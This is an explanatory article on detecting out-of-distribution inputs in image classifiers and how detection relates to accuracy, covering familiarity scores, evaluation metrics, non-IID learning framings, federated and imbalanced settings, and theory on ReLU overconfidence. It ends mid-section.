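# Generalisation on familiar data and detection of unfamiliar data in non-IID deep learning

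## Classifying familiar inputs and flagging unfamiliar ones

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its builders train it on labelled examples and then judge it by how often it picks the right class for new ones. Once in use, it also receives pictures that belong to no class on the list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A dependable system would reject the selfies instead of labelling them as food. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such inputs.

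The same network usually both classifies familiar inputs and flags unfamiliar ones. Some training choices improve both abilities, while others raise accuracy on the known classes but make inputs outside those classes harder to detect.

Training examples come from a source called the training distribution. Textbook theory assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that without some strong assumption linking two distributions, there is no reason to expect that we can learn anything about one from examples of the other. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), or familiar, and inputs from elsewhere are called unfamiliar. Research on non-IID learning studies failures of the IID assumption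 in general, including examples that depend on one another.

### How a classifier reaches an answer

A neural network handles an image in stages. Most of its layers serve to turn the pixels of an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, a list of numbers (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common small network) that describes the picture in terms useful for the task. The last layer then computes one number for each known class $k$, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

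$$z_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training. Logits can take any value, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities, one for each of the $K$ known classes. In the standard form, which *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) also uses, it reads:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

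The softmax probabilities sum to 1 and keep the order of the logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest probability. For example, if a network trained to classify cats, dogs and airplanes produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a picture, softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the network predicts "cat".

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y(x)$ for an example $x$ with true class $y$. The loss is 0.07 if the picture shows a cat and about 3.1 if it shows a dog. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the true class. Because softmax divides by a sum over all classes, raising one class's probability lowers the combined probability of the others, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains.

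Softmax has no option for "none of these", so given a photograph of a bowl of soup, the same network will still divide a total probability of 1 among cat, dog and airplane. An even split would indicate that the image fits no class, but nothing in the loss rewards it, since the training data contained no soup. Even splits are rare because softmax uses the exponential function, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the network assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted.

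The features a detector relies on can also be a problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns whatever separates its known classes from each other and isn't trained to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require knowing how cats differ from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector using those features rated a random airplane, cat or truck as more familiar than a random dog only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

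Li and colleagues conclude that using an ordinary classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally misconceived. The dog experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because its unfamiliar class closely resembles a known one, and they grant that such detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results on standard tests. But the experiment does show that the information a detector needs can be clearly visible in an image and still be missing from the classifier's features.

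### New classes and altered images

Inputs can differ from the training data in more than one way. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use the example of a vision system for a self-driving vehicle whose training images all show cars by day. A bicycle would be a semantic shift, because it is a new kind of object for which the system has no correct label. Cars at night would be a covariate shift, because they look different but the label "car" still applies.

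Wang and colleagues define semantic and covariate shift in terms of an image's attributes. Semantic attributes, such as the shape of a bird's beak, determine the class, while covariate attributes can vary freely without changing it. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of semantic attributes between training and use, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of covariate attributes. Researchers commonly represent covariate shift with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption to ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic renditions of known classes.

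Most researchers in the field reserve "unfamiliar" for images of no known class, and want a system to flag these while still classifying altered images of known classes. A blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) put it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detection method, also counts altered images of known classes as familiar. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some altered images should be flagged. It describes corruption as a continuum from harmless blemishes to artefacts that make the task impossible, and holds that the safe response to the most severe corruption is to discard the prediction. That seems right, though it leaves whoever deploys the system to decide where the boundary lies. The choice of convention determines whether a detector that flags every car at night has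 failed or succeeded, so a reported detection rate means little unless the reader knows which images counted as unfamiliar.

"Generalisation" is looser still, because researchers use it for three different measurements:

- ID accuracy is the share of held-out familiar images that the network classifies correctly: new photographs of cars by day.
- Shifted accuracy is the same share for altered images of known classes: cars at night.
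- Transfer is how well the network's features serve for classes it never learned. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a small new classifier on top of its features using labelled examples of the new classes, and measures that classifier's accuracy. In the driving example, it might sort bicycles from scooters.

The phrase "OOD generalisation" can refer to either shifted accuracy or transfer. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use it for shifted accuracy. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, use it for transfer, and point out that earlier studies of the same trade-off meant something else. As a network's detection improves, its transfer might worsen while its shifted accuracy holds, or the reverse, so a finding about one can't be taken as evidence about the other.

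### Scores of familiarity

A detector gives each input a score $S(x)$, higher for more familiar, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Many detectors are post-hoc: they take an already trained network and read a score off it without changing its weights. The attraction, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) explain in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, is that nobody has to retrain the network and its class predictions stay as they were. (The user does lose the predictions for any familiar images that the detector flags by mistake.)

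The oldest of these scores in deep learning is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar inputs, as a baseline for others to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still hard to surpass. Their own noise experiment had shown that the probability was not a reliable measure of confidence, but they argued that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower probabilities than familiar ones, and that this difference is enough for detection.

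MSP runs into trouble when many known classes look alike. A network that knows dozens of dog breeds may spread its probability over several of them for a perfectly ordinary dog, and the low maximum then makes a familiar picture look strange. For this reason Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the largest logit, before softmax touches it:

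$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k \, z_k(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted a score less prone to the very high softmax values that networks can produce far from their training data. They used all the logits together:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

The energy score here is the negative of the energy, so familiar images have low energy and a high score. *TriScore* (2026) describes its advantage over MSP as keeping the scale of the logits, which softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits 5, 2, 1 and the logits 2, −1, −2 give the same probabilities and an MSP of 0.936, but their energy scores are 5.07 and 2.07.

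Liu and colleagues derive the general relation, which in terms of the scores above is

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{max}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. In one of their examples, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. However, *TriScore* reports that some classes receive systematically larger logits whatever the input, and that the raw energy score mixes this fixed bias with evidence about the image.

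Other detectors go back a stage and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score summarises the training features of each class $c$ by their mean $\mu_c$ and takes the distance to the nearest mean, weighting each direction by the spread $\Sigma$ of the features:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This works best if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption statistically and found that it failed. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training image:

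$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat h$ is the scaled vector and $\hat h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest vector to it in the training set. They used $k = 50$ for a network trained on ten classes.

### Near and far

Three datasets supply the familiar images in most experiments. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million full-sized training photographs in 1,000 classes.

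Experimenters take unfamiliar images from other datasets whose classes do not overlap with the known ones. They call these images near-OOD if they look much like the familiar ones and far-OOD if they hardly do. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near-OOD datasets differ from the familiar data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the photographs in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, and handwritten digits or close-ups of textures are far-OOD.

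The sorting is less principled for ImageNet. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not tell by meaning alone which test sets were near them, so they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did. They put two hard sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near group and three easier ones, including iNaturalist (photographs from nature) and Textures, in the far group. Near-OOD images on this benchmark are therefore harder to detect because of how the groups were chosen, and their difficulty is not a separate finding.

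### Measuring detection

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so Hendrycks and Gimpel could report an AUROC of 90% for the same random noise that received an average probability of 91%, since the real digits mostly scored even higher.

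A working detector also needs a threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at a specific one. It is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, as do most of the works above. Zhang and colleagues swap the two groups, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Swapping the groups does not change AUROC.

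*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports these AUROC values, in per cent, on four of the ImageNet test sets:

| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.88 | 84.41 | 94.02 | 85.04 |
| Maximum logit | 77.57 | 86.44 | 97.21 | 86.23 |
| Energy | 77.03 | 86.10 | 97.36 | 85.84 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.14 | 87.66 | 96.30 | 90.82 |

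The choice of test set affects the results far more than the choice of score. No score is best on every test set, and the supposedly far Textures set is slightly harder than the near NINCO set for the maximum logit and energy scores. The effect of changing the score also depends on the familiar data. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22% on CIFAR-10, but from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene.

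Near-OOD detection remains hard for the most accurate networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes. The most accurate network they tested classified 91.5% of familiar images correctly. Using whichever of 21 detectors worked best on each test set, it accepted as familiar 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 65.0% of the 655 pictures. No combination of network and detector accepted less than 51% of those pictures unless the experimenters supplied the names of the unfamiliar classes in advance.

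Detection can get worse while the classifier's answers all stay the same. Suppose a detector uses MSP, and four familiar images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 while three unfamiliar ones score 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. AUROC is the fraction of the twelve pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the familiar image scores higher. The images at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all three unfamiliar ones, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 score higher than two each, so AUROC is 10/12, or 83%.

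Now suppose that a different training recipe (the full set of choices made in training a network) lowers the two highest probabilities from 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.84 and 0.83 and leaves the other scores alone. Both of these familiar images now score below the unfamiliar image at 0.85, so AUROC drops to 8/12, or 67%. Accuracy stays the same because the most probable class for each image has not changed. FPR95 also stays the same in this example. With only four familiar images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60 in both cases and one of the three unfamiliar images is accepted.

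Detection performance can vary even when accuracy is fixed. Sun and colleagues applied several scores to one ResNet-18 that classifies 94.21% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Averaged over five unfamiliar test sets, FPR95 was 57.67% with MSP, 38.02% with energy and 29.15% with the nearest-neighbour distance. The Mahalanobis score had almost the same average FPR95 as energy, at 37.94%, but a lower AUROC, at 86.50% against 93.05%. Its FPR95 also differed greatly between test sets and was 9.24% on house numbers and 83.50% on photographs of places. Krumpl and colleagues found that accuracy was also an unreliable predictor of detection performance across 56 networks that shared one architecture and one training set but were trained differently.

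## How non-IID learning research frames the problem

An unfamiliar image at test time is only one of many ways the IID assumption can fail. Longbing Cao, a data scientist at Macquarie University, treats these failures as a single subject called non-IID learning. In *Non-iidness learning in behavioral and social data*, Cao (2014) argues that most classical tools of statistics and machine learning rely on the IID assumption, while data about human behaviour show strong couplings and heterogeneity. Purchase records, for example, are coupled when two friends influence each other's purchases, and heterogeneous when teenagers and pensioners buy different things.

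Cao calls the two together "non-IIDness", which is much broader than what statisticians mean by non-IID. The Data Science Lab's *Non-IID thinking, paradigm, informatics, and learning*, a page by Cao's research group, counts causality, co-occurrence and even religious influence among the couplings. It dismisses statistical theories of non-IID data as covering a small part of the subject. In *Beyond i.i.d. non-IID thinking, informatics, and learning* (2022), Cao proposes to build more realistic AI systems by identifying and quantifying these interactions and differences. Almost any real dataset is non-IID in this sense, so calling a dataset non-IID gives little information unless one also specifies which assumption fails and where.

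The conference tutorial *Deep Non-IID Learning* (Zhao and Cao, 2023) describes three problems that non-IID data can cause for neural networks. First, a network trained only on data from one distribution may give confident answers on data from outside it, which is the problem that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses. Second, a network trained only on images of cows on grass and camels in deserts may rely on the background and misclassify a cow on sand, which lowers its accuracy on shifted data. Third, data from several dissimilar sources can misdirect training and prevent a network from converging well, a problem the tutorial associates with federated learning.

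### Distributional vulnerability

In *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021) describe OOD detection as a special setting of non-IID learning in which the mismatch lies between training and test samples. As a result, a network trained only on familiar data may make high-confidence predictions for some unfamiliar inputs, a weakness they call "distributional vulnerability". They use "distributional uncertainty" for the opposite fault, low confidence on familiar inputs. A vulnerable network can still support a good detector, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier did in their tests on random noise.

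They also suspect that every network has its own weak spots, since its parameters depend on its training data and its features depend on its architecture. Their method therefore uses the network itself to find them. It relies on entropy, a measure of how widely the predicted probabilities spread:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is close to 0 when one class has nearly all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable. A sampler searches for inputs with low entropy, and a further step trains the network to spread its probability across the classes for those inputs. The method assumes that the inputs it finds are unfamiliar, but this isn't guaranteed, because a good classifier also gives low entropy on familiar images.

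### A mixture and two questions

Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection*, which also introduces a training method of that name, describe the inputs as a mixture:

$$P(x) = (1-\varepsilon)P_I(x) + \varepsilon P_O(x)$$

Here $P_I$ is the distribution of familiar inputs, $P_O$ is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs in the mixture. The two questions are whether a network can tell if an input from this mixture came from $P_O$, and whether it can assign the right class when the input came from $P_I$.

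The answers depend on different quantities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{\varepsilon P_O(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)P_I(x) + \varepsilon P_O(x)}.$$

Suppose an image is four times as probable under $P_O$ as under $P_I$. The chance that it is unfamiliar is 31% if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and 80% if half are. The best threshold for a detector therefore depends on the fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs that are unfamiliar. The ranking of images stays the same, because for any fixed $\varepsilon$ the probability that an image is unfamiliar rises with the ratio $P_O(x)/P_I(x)$.

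Choosing the class requires a different quantity, $P_I(y \mid x)$, the probability of each known class given that the input is familiar. Softmax estimates this, but nothing in ordinary training makes it estimate the ratio as well. Using softmax probabilities both to choose the class and to judge whether the input is familiar relies on the two quantities being correlated.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that labels have the same distribution in the mixture as in the familiar data, and that input-label pairs do too. Taken literally, the second assumption would make the whole mixture identical to $P_I$, because summing over the labels gives the distribution of inputs. It makes sense only if the pairs exclude unfamiliar inputs, which have no label. In practice, the assumptions mean that adding unlabelled images to training should not change the proportions of the known classes.

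In ordinary OOD detection, $\varepsilon$ is zero during training and positive only when the model is in use. In this setting, the vocabulary of non-IID learning mostly gives new names to existing ideas. For example, "distributional vulnerability" is the overconfidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured in 2016. Zhao, Cao and Lin assume that the familiar samples are IID among themselves, so they do not address dependence between examples, which is half of Cao's subject.

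The tutorial likewise redescribes existing methods without changing them. It presents a convolutional network, the standard design for images, as a way to explore couplings between neighbouring features. It presents Dual Representation Learning, a detection method by the same group, as a way to explore non-IIDness within familiar samples. Zhao and Cao say it is an open question how to measure non-IIDness between familiar and unfamiliar samples beyond a difference in distribution.

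The framing does add a reason to report both answers, because a higher AUROC says nothing about whether retraining has cost the network accuracy. It also draws attention to cases in which the mismatch begins in the training data:

| Setting | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OOD detection | Familiar images | Familiar and unfamiliar images |
| Gray learning | Familiar images and mislabelled unfamiliar ones | Familiar images |
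| Unbalanced classes | Many images of some known classes, few of others | Known classes in equal numbers, and unfamiliar images |
| Federated learning | A different mix of classes on each device | Familiar, altered and unfamiliar images |

### Unfamiliar samples hidden in the training set

Someone sorting pictures into cats, dogs and airplanes may mistakenly label a fox as a dog. Zhao, Cao and Wang (2022), in *Gray Learning from Non-IID Data with Out-of-distribution Samples*, study training sets that contain such errors. They observe that although the label "dog" is wrong, it is still true that the fox is not a cat or an airplane. Such "complementary labels", which name the classes an image does not belong to, are correct for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

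Gray learning combines the usual cross-entropy loss on the written label $y$ with a loss on the complementary labels:

$$L_C(x,y) = -\sum_{k \neq y} \log\bigl(1-p_k(x)\bigr)$$

$$L(x,y) = p_y(x)\,\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \bigl(1-p_y(x)\bigr)\,L_C(x,y)$$

Suppose the network gives the mislabelled fox probabilities of 0.1 for dog, 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for airplane. Cross-entropy is 2.30 and the complementary loss is 1.27. Weighted by 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, they add up to 1.38. The false label has little influence because cross-entropy gets the smaller weight. As training goes on, the network becomes more confident about the genuine examples, which are the majority, and relies more on their written labels.

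The complementary loss does not remove the error. The probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the probability of every class except "dog" still raises the probability of "dog", though more weakly. If a network initially assigns equal probability to 100 classes, the complementary loss raises the logit of the written label 1/99 as strongly as cross-entropy does.

In the main image experiments, unfamiliar pictures with false labels made up 10% of the training set. When the false labels were chosen at random, gray learning raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.1% to 77.2%, while the best of eight alternative methods reached 72.8%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.7% to 95.3%, but an older method reached 95.1%.

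Zhao and colleagues also tested eight small tables of non-image data, where average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.4%. Accuracy on one of them, the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, rose from 59% to 95%. The average gain on the other seven was about 7 percentage points.

They also prove that with ordinary training on contaminated data, the extra error on familiar data is at most $2\varepsilon\, d(P_I,P_O)$ plus terms that shrink as the dataset grows. Here $d$ is the largest difference in error between the two distributions for any network under consideration. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training lost accuracy as they raised the contaminated share from 5% to 50%, while gray learning held steady. The same $2\varepsilon\, d(P_I,P_O)$ term appears in their bound for gray learning, so the bound doesn't explain why its accuracy held steady.

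All of these tests used only familiar data. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. Calibration error fell from 3.07% to 1.93% on CIFAR-10 with random false labels. The results therefore address the second question about the mixture, which class an input belongs to, but don't show whether gray learning makes unfamiliar images easier to flag.

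### Unbalanced classes

Real image datasets often have thousands of pictures of some classes and only a handful of others. Such a dataset can still be IID if the classes appear in the same proportions when the system is used. The mismatch appears when the system has to perform equally well on every class.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined three detection methods on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 100 times as many training images as its rarest. All three tended to flag familiar images from the rare classes as unfamiliar, and to accept unfamiliar images as members of the common classes. FPR95 can hide the first error because it is measured at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of all familiar images. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a detector can accept that many while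 flagging half the images in one class.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a classifier's probabilities apply only to familiar inputs. The full probability that an image belongs to class $y$ is the probability that it is familiar, times the probability of $y$ given that it is familiar. They show that a detector suited to balanced classes would multiply the estimated probability of familiarity by a correction:

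$$\beta(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{K} \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{familiar})}{P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. The factor $\gamma_y(x)$ accounts for differences between the balanced and unbalanced data in how images of one class are distributed, and equals $1/K$ if there are none. For a network trained on 90% cats and 10% trucks, $\beta$ is about 5 for an image to which the network assigns a 99% probability of being a truck, and 0.6 for one to which it assigns a 99% probability of being a cat. Without the correction, the detector scores trucks too low and unfamiliar images that look like cats too high.

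Accounting for class proportions alone did not improve detection. When Liu and colleagues trained a detector with $\gamma$ fixed at a constant, AUROC fell from 90.06% to 89.75%. Letting the network learn $\gamma$ for each class and image raised AUROC to 92.23% and accuracy on the known classes from 78.22% to 79.56%. The formula plausibly explains the direction of the errors, but much of the improvement comes from a learned factor that is harder to interpret.

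The researchers then added the correction to PASCL and COCL, two earlier methods for unbalanced data. Detection and accuracy both improved on all three benchmarks. For PASCL on an unbalanced version of ImageNet, AUROC rose from 68.00% to 74.69% and accuracy from 45.49% to 46.63%. For COCL on unbalanced CIFAR-10, both rose by only 0.27 points. These methods also train on extra unfamiliar images, so the results do not show what balancing would achieve without those images.

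### Clients with different data

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train one network without sharing their data. In the standard method, FedAvg, a server sends the network to the clients, each client trains it on its own examples, and the server averages the results. "Non-IID" in this field usually means that the data differs between clients. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), for instance, assumes that each client draws its examples independently, but from its own distribution.

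*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that accuracy fell by up to about 55% when each client held data from only one class. Giving all clients a small shared set, equal to 5% of the data, raised accuracy by about 30% on CIFAR-10.

Detection raises a further difficulty, because a class that is new to one client may be routine for another. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FOOGD*, count an image as unfamiliar only if its class is missing from every client. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and measured ID accuracy, shifted accuracy on images with altered brightness, and detection of pictures from a dataset of scenes. As the clients went from nearly alike to very different, FedAvg's ID accuracy fell from 86.50% to 68.03% and its AUROC from 85.37% to 58.05%. The table gives results, in per cent, for very different clients:

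| Method | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.03 | 65.44 | 58.05 |
| FedATOL | 55.93 | 54.44 | 86.22 |
| FedRoD | 91.15 | 89.90 | 80.96 |
| FedAvg with FOOGD | 75.09 | 73.71 | 91.21 |
| FedRoD with FOOGD | 93.51 | 92.74 | 91.76 |

FedATOL adapts a detection method to federated training, while FedRoD is a personalised method, meaning that it adapts the network to each client. Liao and colleagues report that personalised methods are generally worse than others at detecting unfamiliar data, and infer a conflict between detection and predicting classes. FedATOL's results fit this, since its accuracy is 12 points lower than FedAvg's and its AUROC is 28 points higher. But FedRoD beats FedAvg on all three measures, and so does FedATOL when the clients are nearly alike. The evidence for a general conflict is therefore weak. FedRoD's accuracy also rises as the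 clients become more different, probably because each personalised network then has fewer classes to tell apart.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FedSDWC*, also report gains on both aims. Their method separates stable features, such as an animal's shape, from changeable ones, such as the background, and lets the changeable features weakly influence the prediction. When clients' data differed greatly, it reached 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 88.82% on the same scene pictures. They left FOOGD, which had scored higher, out of their detection comparison.

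FOOGD combines a new detector with a change in training. The clients together build the detector, a small model of how densely the training features fill each region, and it flags inputs that fall in sparse regions. The training change encourages the network to give similar features to an image and an altered copy of it. Liao and colleagues tested the detector separately by attaching it to the finished FedAvg network. ID accuracy stayed at 68.03%, while AUROC rose from 58.05% with MSP to 88.49%. The full method added less than 3 more points of AUROC and 7 points of accuracy. Most of FedAvg's weakness at detection thus came from scoring images by MSP, because the network's features held far more information about unfamiliar images than MSP used.

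## Theoretical arguments for and against a conflict

A network's accuracy on familiar data depends only on which class receives the largest logit for each image. Detection depends on how the scores of familiar images compare with those of unfamiliar ones. Showing that the two abilities conflict therefore requires explaining why ranking the classes better within each image should worsen the ranking of images by score. Researchers' arguments establish less than that, and they differ on which kind of accuracy would suffer.

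### Confidence far from the training data

Cross-entropy adds up losses on training examples and puts no direct constraint on the network's output anywhere else. A classifier whose input is a single number makes the consequences easy to see. Suppose that every example of one class lies at $x=-1$ and every example of the other at $x=+1$. The network has one weight $w$, and it assigns the logit $wx$ to the positive class and 0 to the negative class. Softmax then gives the positive class the probability

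$$p_+(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}.$$

Any positive $w$ classifies both groups perfectly. But the loss on each training example is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so training keeps pushing $w$ up. The table gives the probability of the predicted class at three inputs:

| Input | $w=2$ | $w=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (familiar) | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| 0.5 (unfamiliar) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 3 (unfamiliar) | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |

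Raising $w$ from 2 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.0003 and leaves accuracy at 100%. It also makes the network much more confident at the input 0.5, where it had no training data. A detector with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 would flag that input when $w = 2$ but accept it when $w = 8$.

The ranking of the inputs does not change, because MSP here rises with distance from zero for any positive $w$. An unfamiliar input at 0.5 always scores lower than a familiar input, and one at 3 always scores higher. With either weight, AUROC is therefore 100% against unfamiliar inputs at 0.5 and 0% against those at 3. Overconfidence and poor detection are separate faults, and in this example further training worsens overconfidence without affecting detection. The failure at 3 comes from the choice of score, since a detector that measured distance to the nearest training example would flag both points.

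Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep ReLU networks share the failure at 3. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built with it divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit has the form $z_k(x) = v_k^\top x + a_k$.

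Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $t$. A straight path that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so the path eventually stays in one region for good. There the logits change in proportion to $t$, each at its own rate. If class $m$ has the fastest-growing logit, then

$$p_m(tx) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m} e^{\,t(v_k-v_m)^\top x \,+\, a_k-a_m}}.$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards 0, so confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction if no two classes share a $v_k$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, only delays the effect.

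Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the construction by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which usually pushes pixels out of range. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images.

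The overconfidence depends on the form of the network, not on its accuracy or the cross-entropy loss. The proof applies to ReLU classifiers regardless of how accurate they are, and Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for radial basis function networks trained with the same loss. In these networks, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data all the bumps vanish, so the logits become equal and the prediction approaches an even split. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a guarantee against this overconfidence for ReLU networks by adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

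A network's high confidence far from its training data can be reduced without lowering its accuracy. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised the highest confidence they could find near each one. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the level of an even split over ten classes, while the error rate on familiar images went from 8.87% to 8.44%. AUROC against photographs of house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, but detection of the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 did not improve, with AUROC going from 85.6% to 85.2%.

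More realistic inputs often lower confidence instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. With cross-entropy loss, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is an even split when the classes are balanced. They saw this drift on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions.

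Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced features that lay largely outside the directions to which the weights respond, so the signal weakened from layer to layer and the constants $b_k$ increasingly determined the logits. This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, because their shifted inputs did not grow without limit. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to mislead the network. Most of their tests used altered images of known classes, so they offer less evidence about new classes. For altered images, the drift has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the network should still classify them.

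### Information that training may discard

A better score can't recover information that the features have lost. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that training a classifier causes exactly this kind of loss. They rely on the information bottleneck principle, according to which a network keeps what it needs to predict the label and compresses away the rest. The principle uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the average amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label and $D$ the features, training is supposed to maximise

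$$I(D;Y) - \beta\, I(X;D),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression.

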